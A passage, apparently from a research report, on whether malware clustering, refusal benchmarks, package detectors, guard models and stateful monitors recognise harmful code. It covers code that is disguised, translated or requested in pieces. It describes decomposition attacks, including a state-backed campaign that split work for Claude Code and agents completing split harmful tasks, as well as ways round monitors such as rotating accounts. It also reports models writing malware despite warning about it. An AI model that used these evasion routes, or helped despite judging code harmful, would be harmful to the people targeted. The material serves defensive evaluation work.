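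Software that groups malware by code structure must first turn each file back into readable instructions. It can then compare blocks of instructions, the order in which those blocks can run, or which functions call which others. This method tolerates some changes to the code's text, as a detector of Type 3 clones does.

Both methods have trouble with packed malware, which keeps its real code compressed or encrypted until it runs. Defenders can get around this by running the sample in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the program does, because the program has to unpack itself before it can act. However, the recording covers only what happened during that run.

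No grouping method is best for every sample. In *DUET*, Hu and Shin combine grouping by structure with grouping by behaviour because each works better on some types of malware. They also warn that different grouping algorithms, and even repeated runs of the same one, can give contradictory results.

### Scoring a set of groups

Researchers score a grouping against a reference grouping that they believe is correct. They call the scores "precision" and "recall", but these terms have different meanings here than they do for a filter. Precision is the fraction of all samples that belong to the most common family in their group. Recall is the fraction of all samples that are in the group containing the most members of their family.

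Suppose ten samples belong to three families: five to A, three to B and two to C. A tool sorts them into the groups AAAA, ABBB and CC. The most common family in each group has 4, 3 and 2 samples there, so precision is 9/10. The most samples from A, B and C that share a group are also 4, 3 and 2, so recall is 9/10 too.

| Groups | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AAAA, ABBB, CC | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AAAA, ABBBCC (two groups merged) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
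| AA, AA, ABBB, CC (one group split) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Ten groups of one | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| One group of ten | 0.5 | 1.0 |

When a tool merges groups, recall stays the same or rises, and precision stays the same or falls. Splitting groups has the opposite effect. A tool can therefore get perfect recall by putting every sample in one group, or perfect precision by putting each sample in its own group, without recognising anything.

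Fingerprints tend to split a malware family into separate groups. Joyce and colleagues tested four kinds on 3,095 Windows samples. The strictest had a precision of 0.998 but a recall of 0.264, and even the loosest reached a recall of only 0.382.

### One behavioural pipeline

Bayer, Milani Comparetti and colleagues (2009) did much better in *Scalable, Behavior-Based Malware Clustering* with a five-step system that grouped samples by what they did in a sandbox.

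1. It runs each sample on an emulated Windows PC and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. The sample can download files and contact chat servers, but the system redirects other traffic to a prepared machine, which accepts emails without delivering them.
2. It summarises the recording as a behavioural profile, which lists objects such as files and network connections and what the program did to each. If one program reads 256 bytes at once and another reads one byte 256 times, their profiles contain the same entry. The system also replaces names that change from run to run, such as those of temporary files, with placeholders.
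3. It breaks the profile into features, such as "created this file", and discards any feature that only one sample has.
4. It measures the similarity of two samples by dividing the number of features they share by the number that either has. If two photo editors have nine features each and share eight, they have ten features between them and a similarity of 0.8.
5. It joins the most similar samples first and stops when no remaining pair has a similarity above 0.7. A chain of similar samples can therefore bring two quite different ones into the same group.

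Comparing every pair in a collection of 75,692 samples would have required about 2.9 billion comparisons. Bayer and colleagues used a hashing method that tends to give similar samples the same value, and compared only the 67 million pairs that matched. Grouping the whole collection took 2 hours and 18 minutes.

The second step is a way to choose e, the part of a program's behaviour that counts. When Bayer and colleagues grouped samples by raw system calls, their best result was a precision of 0.874 and a recall of 0.750. Grouping by profiles raised precision to 0.977 and recall to 0.981. Ignoring irrelevant detail probably accounts for much of the improvement, though the profiles also included information about network traffic and copied data that the raw calls lacked.

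For their main test, Bayer and colleagues ran six antivirus programs on 14,212 samples and kept the 2,658 whose family most of the programs agreed on. After correcting the labels by hand, they had 84 families. Their system produced 87 groups, with a precision of 0.984 and a recall of 0.930.

The method's mistakes show how much it depends on the recording. One group contained 25 samples from ten families whose only similarity was that they all crashed and triggered the same Windows error report. In another case, a program would encrypt the user's documents if the year was 2012, but the recording captured only the check of the year.

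The system also correctly grouped a family of diallers, programs that make calls through a modem. The emulated PC had no modem, but the diallers' other behaviour was distinctive enough to group them. That behaviour can match a sample with known relatives, but it would not help a filter determine whether an unfamiliar program is harmful.

### Looking for a behaviour in changed code

In *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (2005), Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues tried to recognise a program's behaviour without running it. Commercial scanners at the time searched for fixed patterns of instructions, so small changes to the code could evade them. The researchers instead wrote templates, which are short descriptions of a behaviour with placeholders for details such as variable names and memory addresses.

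A harmless template might describe a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n and stores the total in memory. A program satisfies the template if some sequence of its instructions leaves the same values in memory as the template would with its placeholders filled in. The program must also make any system calls in the template in the same order, though it may make others in between. A summing loop with new variable names and irrelevant extra lines would satisfy this template.

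The formula n(n+1)/2 would also satisfy the definition, since it stores the same total. But Christodorescu and colleagues' detector would probably miss it, because the detector searches for a counterpart to each instruction in the template. Every match the detector reports meets the definition, but it misses some matches, as any such detector must, because the general problem is undecidable.

Christodorescu and colleagues define a family as all programs that satisfy a given set of templates. This suits malware better than strict equivalence, because variants often add features, and a program that gains a feature still satisfies the old templates. The Sobig worm, for example, went through versions A to F in 2003, each with small features added or changed.

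In tests, a single template detected several variants of the Netsky and Bagle worms. In *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2007) later proved that the detector catches every variant that differs only by certain common obfuscations. This qualifies the view that no filter can recognise every rewrite. A filter can provably recognise every rewrite of certain kinds, but only if someone specifies the behaviour and the kinds of change in advance. A template also describes what code does rather than what it is for, and one of the paper's main examples, a loop that decrypts data, appears in plenty of legitimate software.

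### Unreliable labels

All these scores depend on the reference labels, which often come from antivirus products. Vendors use different names for the same family, and their products sometimes give a generic name or the wrong one. Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues (2016), in *AVCLASS*, acknowledge this inconsistency but point out that researchers often have no other labels. Their tool, AVClass, cleans up the names from many products and picks the most common.

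Joyce and colleagues checked this practice against expert analysis. They read thousands of published reports to build MOTIF, a set of 3,095 samples from 454 families. AVClass named the right family for only 46.78% of them. A majority vote of antivirus products scored higher, at 62.10%, but only because this figure excludes 1,198 samples on which no name won a majority. Counting those as failures lowers it to about 38%. For 18.64% of the samples, no product gave the correct name.

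AVClass had scored much higher on older test sets. On Malheur, for example, it had a precision of 0.904 and a recall of 0.983, compared with 0.763 and 0.674 on MOTIF. But Malheur's labels came from a majority vote of antivirus products, so the test largely compared one vote with another. Precision and recall also ignore family names, so a tool can consistently give a family the wrong name without lowering its score.

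*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025), a newer tool, does better on the same data. It estimates which families each antivirus product tends to confuse and weights that product's votes accordingly. It named the right family for 64.16% of the MOTIF samples and 56.88% of those in MalPedia, another collection whose labels do not come from antivirus products.

Many of ClarAVy's errors confused closely related families. Of 168 MalPedia files that it wrongly labelled Zeus, 133 belonged to families built from Zeus's source code. Whether those labels are mistakes depends on where one draws the boundary of a family. A wrong name also doesn't mean that the malware went undetected, since antivirus companies care more about detecting a malicious file than about naming it. ClarAVy's 64% therefore doesn't measure the share of malware that antivirus products catch.

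### Easy and unbalanced test sets

Li and colleagues suspected that Bayer's test was too easy, because it kept only samples on which antivirus programs agreed. To check, they ran three plagiarism detectors on the same samples. These tools were designed to find copied software, such as students' assignments, not to analyse malware. The detectors did about as well as Bayer's system, with F-measures (which combine precision and recall into one number) between 0.943 and 0.960, compared with 0.956 for Bayer's.

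Li and colleagues then assembled 1,114 new samples on which four antivirus programs agreed. Bayer's system scored a precision of 0.604 and a recall of 0.659, and the plagiarism detectors did no better overall. Agreement between antivirus programs evidently doesn't guarantee an easy test. Li and colleagues considered their original suspicion unresolved.

They found a clearer problem in the sizes of the families. The two largest made up 48.5% and 27% of Bayer's test set, while the largest in the new set made up only 14%. A tool that recognised Bayer's two largest families and put every other sample into a single group would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.82, even though it couldn't tell the other 82 families apart.

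Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with eight samples. If one family has seven members and the other has one, any division of the samples into groups of seven and one scores at least 7/8 on both measures. If each family has four members, 36 of the 70 ways to choose the first group of four give only 4/8. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence of accurate grouping when families are similar in size.

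When Li and colleagues cut Bayer's two largest families to 200 samples each, the F-measure fell from 0.956 to 0.815. That is still well above the result on the new samples, so family size explains only part of the difference.

### Change over time

Even an unchanged detector can get worse as malware changes, a problem researchers call concept drift. According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), the main sources of drift are changes within families, such as new functions and obfuscation. *FARM* (2026) distinguishes these changes from the arrival of new families.

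New families were very hard to spot in the MOTIF malware dataset. Joyce and colleagues withheld 131 samples, each the only one from its family, and tested whether three standard methods for finding outliers could pick them out from samples of known families. One method found none of them. The best found 38%, and only 23% of the samples it marked as new came from new families.

Recent results on known families are better, but they were obtained under favourable conditions. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) reports 92.08% accuracy at detecting drift within six families, using a procedure that requires each sample's family label. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) covers only the five largest of 240 Android families, because it needs enough samples over a long period. This restriction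 is reasonable for studying drift, but most families in MOTIF have five samples or fewer.

Researchers now have larger and harder tests. *EMBER2024* (2025) provides data on more than 3.2 million malicious and harmless files and includes a separate challenge set of evasive malware.

### Malware rewritten by language models

Language models could make variants easier to produce. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) summarises an early test with GPT-3.5 in which antivirus products' detection of rewritten malware varied widely.

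In *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring*, Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify the malware family of an Android app from its functions and the calls between them. Four types of classifier were right 92–95% of the time on samples like those in the training data, but only 55–59% of the time on a set chosen to differ from that data.

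They then had a small language model rewrite 100 training samples and 100 test samples, and tried one type of classifier on the rewrites. As a defence, they used another language model to write variants of the training samples and retrained the classifier on them as well.

| Samples | Original accuracy | Best accuracy after retraining on the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten versions of training samples | 48% | 70% |
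| Rewritten versions of unseen samples | 34% | 44% |

The 48% is striking because the classifier had trained on the original versions of those programs. It had apparently learned to rely too much on how the code was written rather than on what it did. Retraining helped with both sets, but much less with unseen programs. OpenAI's safeguards similarly worked better against variants of known attacks than against new ones.

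These figures probably overstate the danger. The classifier had to name the family, and a program it assigned to the wrong family might still look malicious to an antivirus product. Tran and colleagues also never compiled or ran the rewritten code, so some rewrites may no longer work, and a classifier that fails to recognise a broken program hasn't necessarily missed a threat. With only 100 samples in each set, the percentages are uncertain by about ten points either way.

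### What carries over to a coding assistant

The lessons about testing apply here almost unchanged. If a provider takes its test labels from existing classifiers, a new classifier can score well by repeating their mistakes. If most of the harmful test cases are versions of a few programs, a high average can hide failures on the rest. If the same model wrote the rewrites for both training and testing, the score doesn't show how the classifier would handle rewrites from other sources. OpenAI partly addressed the last problem by testing GPT-6 Astra with an unfamiliar attacker.

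The accuracy figures carry over much less well. Bayer's and Li's test sets contained only malware, so their results don't measure how often a method would mistake a harmless program for a harmful one. This is the more important error for a filter on a coding assistant, because nearly all requests are harmless.

Analysts also have a finished program, which they can run and compare with known samples. A filter often has only a fragment, which may be impossible to run. Fragments are also hard to match against templates. If one template for merge sort describes splitting a list and another describes joining two sorted lists, a function that only joins lists matches just the second. Accepting a single match would flag many unrelated programs, but requiring both would miss the fragment.

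A coding assistant's filter has some advantages. It usually reads source code that hasn't been packed, along with a conversation that may explain what the code is for. If the assistant is an agent that runs the code it writes on the provider's machines, the provider can record the program's behaviour much as a sandbox does. The provider could also compare finished programs with known families during log review, which doesn't have to keep up with the conversation.

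But the filter has to decide before the user gets the code. Antivirus companies can correct a missed detection with an update, which may still protect computers the malware hasn't reached. Their verdicts can also take time to settle, so Joyce and colleagues used samples from expert reports at least seven months old.

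## Do models and filters recognise harmful code that has been disguised or translated?

Researchers usually test coding assistants by asking them for malicious programs and counting the refusals. *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) gave 11 language models 473 such prompts. Of these, 282 described a malicious program in words and asked for the code. The other 191 supplied malicious code from GitHub and asked the model to fill in a missing part or translate the code into another programming language.

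On average, the models refused 40.36% of the requests based on descriptions but only 11.52% of those based on existing code (15.36% for completion and 7.29% for translation). GPT-4, the best-known model, refused 53.9% of the description-based requests and 8.9% of the code-based ones. These models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. But the gap between the two types of request may mean that the models failed to recognise malicious programs when they were given code instead of a description.

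### What a missing refusal means

A model may help with a malicious program because it fails to identify what the code does. It may also identify what the code does but not classify it as harmful, or classify it as harmful and help anyway. These failures need different remedies. Better code reading would help with the first, but not when the model has already recognised that it is translating a virus.

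RMCBench can't distinguish these failures, because Chen and colleagues recorded only whether each model refused. They suggest that code takes more effort to interpret than prose, which distracts the model from safety. That is possible, but the wording of the descriptions explains some of the gap more simply. The models refused 60.80% of the 80 descriptions that contained an openly malicious word, such as "virus", but only 28.43% of the 102 that contained neither such a word nor a jailbreak. In the code tasks, the instruction was an ordinary programming request and only the code was malicious, so 28.43% is the fairer comparison. Using it reduces the gap by about two-fifths.

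The models refused completion prompts twice as often as translation prompts, even though the translation prompts contained the whole program and the completion prompts left part of it out. This difference is also hard to explain only by how well the models understood the code. The completion prompts included comments describing what the missing part should do, which may have given the models more words to react to.

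Chen and colleagues also conclude that models refuse less often as the input gets longer. However, their percentages for the different lengths add up to 100, so they seem to show each length's share of all refusals, not the refusal rate at each length. If most of the prompts were short, most of the refusals could be too, even if length had no effect.

A more direct test would ask a model in one conversation whether a program is malicious, and in another to translate it. A model that said yes and then translated the program would be helping despite judging it harmful. *Think Before You Code* (2026) describes another way to detect this, by recording both whether the model's code contains harmful content and whether the model warns about it. A warning followed by the harmful code shows that the model recognised the problem. The scheme was designed for harmful text in places such as comments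 and variable names, but it would also work for malware. RMCBench puts answers with and without a warning in the same category.

### Refusal by newer models

In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), Li, Gao and colleagues sent 320 plain requests for malicious code to 29 models, which refused 60.93% of them on average.

Another test from 2025, JAWS-Bench, gave the 182 RMCBench descriptions that contain no jailbreak to coding agents built on seven newer models. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports that the agents accepted 61% of these requests. The models in the original study had failed to refuse about 57% of the same requests, so there was no sign of progress. But JAWS-Bench also found that turning a model into an agent made attacks about 1.6 times as likely to succeed, which may have hidden an improvement in the models. When the agents had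 to complete partly written malicious programs, the attacks succeeded 71% to 75% of the time.

The strongest models of 2026 refuse much more often. As noted earlier, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks with its classifiers switched off. This is good evidence that refusal has improved in general, but the set is not RMCBench, and the result doesn't show how often Astra would refuse to translate a malicious program.

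### Why refusal rates are hard to compare

Young and Moody review 13 collections of prompts, published between 2023 and 2025, that test whether models refuse requests for malicious code. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and differ in what they ask for, how they ask for it and how they score the answers. Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different collections are not comparable.

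In unpublished tests that Young and Moody cite, 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models. Harmful code may run as written, without anyone having to turn an explanation into a working attack.

To separate the two kinds of request, Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, combined 6,675 prompts from eight collections and had five language models label each one. A majority of the models labelled 4,748 as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge, and four prompts got no majority. The proportions differed greatly between collections. Suppose a model refuses 50% of requests for code and 95% of requests for knowledge. Its overall refusal rate would depend heavily on the collection:

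| Collection | Requests for code | Requests for knowledge | The model's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | 0 | 50% |
| CySecBench (the part used) | 702 | 1,118 | 78% |
| AdvBench | 123 | 393 | 84% |

The labels seem fairly reliable. Young and Moody had previously labelled 3,133 of the prompts with a panel of five different models, and the earlier and later labels matched for 94.45% of them. But the labels record only the content of each request, not whether a model should refuse it.

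Fleiss' kappa, the usual statistic for agreement among several judges, can be misleading when nearly all votes fall in one category. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On RMCBench, pairs of judges agreed 97.5% of the time, but kappa was about −0.01. Nearly every vote was for "code", so judges voting at random in the same proportions would also have agreed about 97.5% of the time. A low kappa in such a case is not evidence of bad labels.

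The labelling also triggered some false positives. A company hosting one of the five judges blocked 123 of the prompts, 115 of them from AdvBench, even though Young and Moody had asked only for a one-word label. The company's filter apparently reacted to the quoted request rather than to the labelling task.

The wording of requests can change what a refusal test measures. The ASTRA collection presents its requests as professional work such as security testing or compliance audits. A model that refuses them may have recognised the pretext, or it may refuse real professionals too. The Scam2Prompt collection consists of ordinary-looking developer requests that lead models to put links to scam websites in their code. The researchers built it from requests that had all worked on four models from 2024, and seven models from 2025 then added such links in 12.7% to 43.8% of cases. Since an innocent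 developer could send the same request, the model should write the program without the scam link rather than refuse.

Results also depend on how answers are scored. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the answers in RMCBench and checked 269 of its labels by hand. GPT-4 had found all 60 refusals but had also counted five other answers as refusals, which would inflate the refusal rate slightly. Whether the code has to work matters more. The JAWS-Bench agents accepted 61% of the plain requests, but only 27% ended in code that ran from start to finish. The lower figure is closer to how much help an attacker gets, though the acceptance rate is a better measure of how often a model is willing to help.

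None of the 13 collections includes a figure for how often independent judges agreed on the refusal labels, so small differences between models may come from differences in scoring.

### Understanding code with misleading names

A small study from April 2026 comes closer to separating what a model understands from what it writes. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 two harmless JavaScript programs that had misleading names in their code. One lays out a diagram by simulating forces between its points, and the other finds a path across a grid. In the first, for example, the force that pushes points apart was called "attraction".

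When the code was readable, Opus worked out from the arithmetic that the names were wrong. Guzmán Lorenzo then obfuscated the programs and asked Opus to make them readable again. At least some of the wrong names survived in every run of the basic test (eight runs with the first program and five with the second). But in 15 of 17 runs with the first program, Opus still correctly described what the code did, often in a comment beside the wrong name.

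Telling Opus to check the names didn't help. It kept the wrong names in all 12 runs with various instructions, including ones that asked it to compare each name with the mathematics. When asked for a fresh implementation instead, it used "attraction" in only one of five runs and never used the second program's wrong names. Opus could evidently choose the right names, but it tended to keep the existing ones when asked to restore the code.

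This is a very small study. Its 192 runs cover 50 conditions, most with only three to six runs, and it used two programs and almost entirely one model. Guzmán Lorenzo, the only author, scored the 15 of 17 by hand, knowing which names were wrong. Since the programs were harmless, the result doesn't show whether misleading names would stop Opus from recognising malware. It does suggest that the code a model writes can be a poor guide to what the model has understood. A provider that had one model tidy up obfuscated code for a classifier would be wise to give the classifier the model's description as well.

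The study also tested refusals in a few runs. Opus refused all three times when the readable code contained functions that behaved like malware. It never refused in five runs with the harmless program that had misleading names, but it refused all five times when the request described work on that program as a security task. Guzmán Lorenzo detected refusals by searching for words such as "malware", which a helpful answer to a security question might also contain, although a hand check of ten runs found no mistakes. If the refusals were real, they were false positives caused by the wording of the request. Security researchers made a similar complaint about Fable 5's filters.

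Other disguises do stop models from understanding code. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested whether models could find indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that help defenders identify malware. Most models did well when the code was only rearranged or renamed, but failed almost completely when the indicators were encrypted, even when the key was in the code. Some models flagged uncertainty, and a filter can send such cases for a closer check. Running the program in a sandbox may reveal what a model can't decrypt by reading.

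### Detecting malicious packages

Refusal tests measure both whether a model recognises harmful code and how it decides to respond. Detection tests measure only recognition, since the task is just to judge whether code is harmful. Many detection tests use packages of reusable code from public repositories, where criminals upload malicious packages and have good reason to disguise them.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, built a detector called PyGuard for PyPI, the main repository of Python packages.

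1. They ran four existing scanners on 18,137 packages and collected the code that the scanners flagged, rightly or wrongly.
2. A language model described each piece of code as a sequence of general actions, such as reading a file and sending data. Code that sends data with one library gets the same description as code that uses another.
3. An algorithm searched for sequences that appeared only, or almost only, in malicious code or in harmless code. This produced 304 patterns.
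4. PyGuard compares a new package with these patterns. If the match is not decisive, a language model compares the code with similar malicious and harmless examples.

Like Bayer and colleagues' behavioural profiles, the descriptions in the second step discard details that a rewrite usually changes. Guo and colleagues had experts check the descriptions of 500 pieces of code, and 92.2% were entirely correct. Most of the errors were actions the model had invented.

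On 4,757 packages held out for testing, PyGuard was 99.50% accurate, with two false positives among 2,394 harmless packages. This implies that it missed about 22 of the 2,363 malicious ones, so its recall was about 99%. Guo and colleagues then used an automatic tool to obfuscate 1,050 malicious and 1,019 harmless packages from the test set. Accuracy fell only to 98.28%, or about 36 errors. Recall would be over 96% even if all 36 were missed malware, and the false-positive rate would be about 3.5% if they were all false positives.

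This is the best evidence here that a model-based detector can recognise disguised code, but the test may have been easier than it looks, partly because one tool produced all the disguises. Criminals also tend to upload the same code in many packages. The 8,543 malicious packages that Guo and colleagues used to find patterns contained only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code. If the test set had similar duplicates, PyGuard had already learned from some of the code it was tested on.

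About half of the packages in the test set were malicious, whereas *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) estimates that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for each malicious one. At PyPI's ratio, PyGuard's false-positive rate on ordinary packages would produce about one false alarm for every 16 correct detections. A false-positive rate of 3.5% would produce more than two false alarms for each correct detection.

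Ryan and colleagues tested 13 language models on their own, with different instructions and settings. Recall, the share of malicious files caught, fell below 50% in only 1.6% of configurations, but precision, the share of flagged files that were malicious, fell below 50% in 51% of them. GPT-4.1 did far better than the other models, with almost no errors. The detection test used only ten malicious files and 93 harmless ones, so each missed malicious file lowered recall by ten percentage points.

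In a larger test on all 370 malicious packages in their collection, Ryan and colleagues had the models identify what made each package malicious. The models found only 41% of the warning signs that experts had marked. When they reported that code was written to evade detection, they were usually right (94% precision), but they caught only 38% of such cases. A model can therefore correctly flag a package without identifying much of what is wrong with it. That may be good enough for a filter, but a detector that flags code for looking generally suspicious is likely to flag harmless code that looks similar.

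Obfuscation can make this problem worse. *Digital Camouflage* (2025) tested three models on code before and after a compiler had obfuscated it. The reported task was to spot vulnerable functions, although the paper's title mentions malware. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80% to 52.5%, which is close to guessing. Its recall fell from 85% to about 80%, while its false-positive rate rose from 25% to 75%. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 90% of the vulnerable functions after obfuscation, but its false-positive rate rose from 40% to 70%. After obfuscation, both models flagged most of the code, so their high recall is not evidence that they understood it. Both are much weaker than current models.

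A detector can also miss harmful code by never reading it. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes how obfuscating malicious code, or bundling it with harmless packages, can make files so large that model-based detectors skip them. The CASHEWS software cleans up JavaScript files before a model reads them. It decodes hidden text, finds operations that could do damage, and traces back to the code that leads to them. This reduced the total cost of analysis by 34.6%. The median cleaning time was 30 seconds, which would be too slow for checking every answer in a conversation but acceptable for reviewing logs.

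### Translation into another programming language

Changing the programming language seems to cause capable detectors little trouble. Guo and colleagues tested PyGuard on 1,762 JavaScript packages, using patterns it had learned only from Python. It was 98.07% accurate, which means it made 34 errors and had a recall of at least 95%. In Sun and colleagues' equivalence tests, o4-mini did about as well across languages as within one.

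Comparing these results with RMCBench's 7.29% refusal rate suggests that the change of language is not the main obstacle for a current model. Whether the assistant checks for harm when a user asks only for a translation may matter more. The comparison does not show that the older models recognised the programs they translated, because PyGuard uses a newer model that has been told to look for malware, and the JavaScript packages were separate programs, not translations of the Python ones.

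Refusal rates in RMCBench also varied with the language of the supplied code, from 0% to about 16%. Chen and colleagues think this may be because the models were trained more on some languages than others. The kinds of malware also differed between languages, so language may not explain the whole difference.

### Requests in other human languages

Guard models are easier to compare across human languages, because researchers can translate the same conversation and check whether the verdict changes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a test of whether a small guard model could identify harmful assistant answers in 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. Of the 29,053 answers, 16.6% were harmful. The guard missed 360 of these and wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless answers, so its recall was about 93% and its false-positive rate about 6%.

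The guard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English but 22.2% in Hindi, a large difference that these averages don't show. Most of the other languages were much closer to English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) also warns that high scores in English don't carry over to African languages with little training data.

According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard that can reason in a language can still do badly in it because its training never taught it where to draw the line between safe and unsafe in that language. The results of *IndicGuard* (2026) fit this explanation. After training on English and ten Indian languages, a guard had an average F-measure of 0.891 on English prompts and 0.879 on the others. The gap between languages can therefore be made very small, but the result doesn't settle the explanation, because training may also have improved the guard's understanding of the Indian languages.

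The researchers tested these guards on harmful conversations in general, so the results may not carry over to classifiers that read code. A harmful answer in Hindi is mostly Hindi prose, but a program requested in Hindi can be the same as one requested in English.

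## Can a harmful program be recognised when it is requested in pieces?

PyGuard and similar detectors can handle disguised and translated code because they analyse the whole program. A filter that checks one message at a time cannot do this when a user requests a program in pieces.

### What one message leaves out

A function that joins two sorted lists could be part of merge sort, but programmers also use such functions to combine log files or update mailing lists. Even a classifier that identified exactly what the function does could show only that the user might be building merge sort, but probably isn't.

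OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of prompts, including requests to modify code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on their context. In a case described in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), ChatGPT refused direct requests for malware from accounts that OpenAI linked to Russian-speaking criminals, but it supplied some building blocks, which the company calls "not inherently malicious". The criminals probably assembled them elsewhere. The history was more revealing than the individual requests, because the same operator kept returning to the same code across conversations and several accounts. OpenAI banned the accounts, but found no evidence that its models had given the criminals abilities they could not have got from public sources.

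Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a larger case. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty companies and government agencies, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent and hid the overall purpose from the model. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them.

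Anthropic's investigators could reconstruct the task from its parts, but not in time to prevent all of the harm. The case is only partly about harmful code, because the attackers mainly wanted the agent to carry out an operation, not to supply a finished program.

### How a stateful monitor weighs evidence

A stateful monitor can combine signals that are too weak to act on individually. Suppose one user in 10,000 is building a forbidden program, and these users send a certain kind of request twice as often as everyone else. If the requests are independent evidence, each one doubles the odds that its sender is building such a program.

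| Requests of this kind from one user | Probability that the user is malicious |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 7 | 1.3% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 20 | 99% |

No provider would block a user over a probability of 0.02%, so a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests would never act, but a monitor that keeps one could act after 14 or 20 requests.

In practice the requests are not independent. A security researcher might send twenty of them in a week for a single legitimate reason, and a monitor that only counted them would wrongly rate harmful intent as almost certain. A good monitor also has to judge whether the requests combine into something harmful, so researchers who build monitors usually have a language model read the requests together.

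The monitor also needs a rule for what to keep, since a busy user's full history may be too long for a model to read at every request. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tried two rules. One keeps only the user's most recent requests, fewer than a hundred of them, so an important early request eventually drops out. The other keeps the most suspicious requests, however old they are:

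1. A classifier scores each new request on its own.
2. The monitor stores the user's 30 highest-scoring requests.
3. A language model reads the stored requests together, starting with the most suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is "harmful", the provider refuses the user's later requests.

This takes fairly little compute, because the model reads only 30 requests even if the user has sent 400. But it depends on the classifier in the first step, which judges each message on its own. Each piece of a harmful program has to look at least slightly suspicious, because pieces that look no more suspicious than the user's other requests may never get into the store.

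### Results on split questions

Brown and colleagues tested this monitor with questions about biology and cybersecurity, not requests for code. They wanted harmful questions that well-guarded models refused and weak models usually got wrong, so that an attacker would have a reason to seek a strong model's help. About 1% of their 4,800 candidates passed every check, leaving 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity ones. A language model split these into smaller questions. For harmless cases, it also split questions on similar subjects that leading models answer freely.

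Llama Guard 3, a small guard model, was little better than guessing at telling the two kinds of smaller question apart, with an AUC of 0.60. It did better on jailbreak prompts, with an AUC of 0.71. Training it on examples of each raised the AUC to 0.76 for split questions and 0.89 for jailbreak prompts.

The 0.76 is probably slightly inflated, because the same model wrote the split questions for both training and testing. Even with this advantage, the guard model would rank a harmful piece below a harmless one about a quarter of the time.

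Brown and colleagues then simulated users who each sent 10 to 400 requests, and had models judge the stored requests together. Compared with judging single requests, the trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, while Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping a record therefore seems to help much more when a capable model reads it.

Because misuse is so rare, an AUC of 0.86 is well short of what a provider would need to block users automatically. Every classifier tested also had a considerably higher false-positive rate when harmful requests made up only a small part of a malicious user's history. The method assumes that the provider can connect all of a user's requests, which a user can prevent by rotating accounts.

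### Agents that get each part separately

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how agents behave when nothing in the conversation connects the parts. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, messages, stored files and similar services. They gave seven agents each task whole, then in three to nine parts, clearing the conversation history between parts. The agent could still use any files or data it had left from earlier parts. A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any part of it.

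| Model | Whole tasks refused | Split tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |

Six of the seven models refused at least 88.3% of the whole tasks, so they were clearly able to recognise the harm. Without the history, they refused at most 16.6% of the split tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models tested from their companies, refused more of the split tasks than their companies' older models but still let through about five in six.

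Guard models did no better when Kothamasu and colleagues showed them the parts one at a time. The three models tested labelled about 97% of all 1,522 parts harmless. A human annotator agreed with them on 95% to 99% of a sample of 150 parts, so the models had mostly judged the parts correctly. Lowering their thresholds would mainly have blocked ordinary office work.

The six models that refused nearly all of the whole tasks fully completed between 43% and 68% of the split ones, and their failures were usually mistakes rather than refusals. A small Llama model whose refusals had been removed attempted all of the whole tasks but completed none. This suggests that splitting the tasks gave access to abilities that a weak unguarded model lacks, although a stronger open-weight model might have completed some of the tasks.

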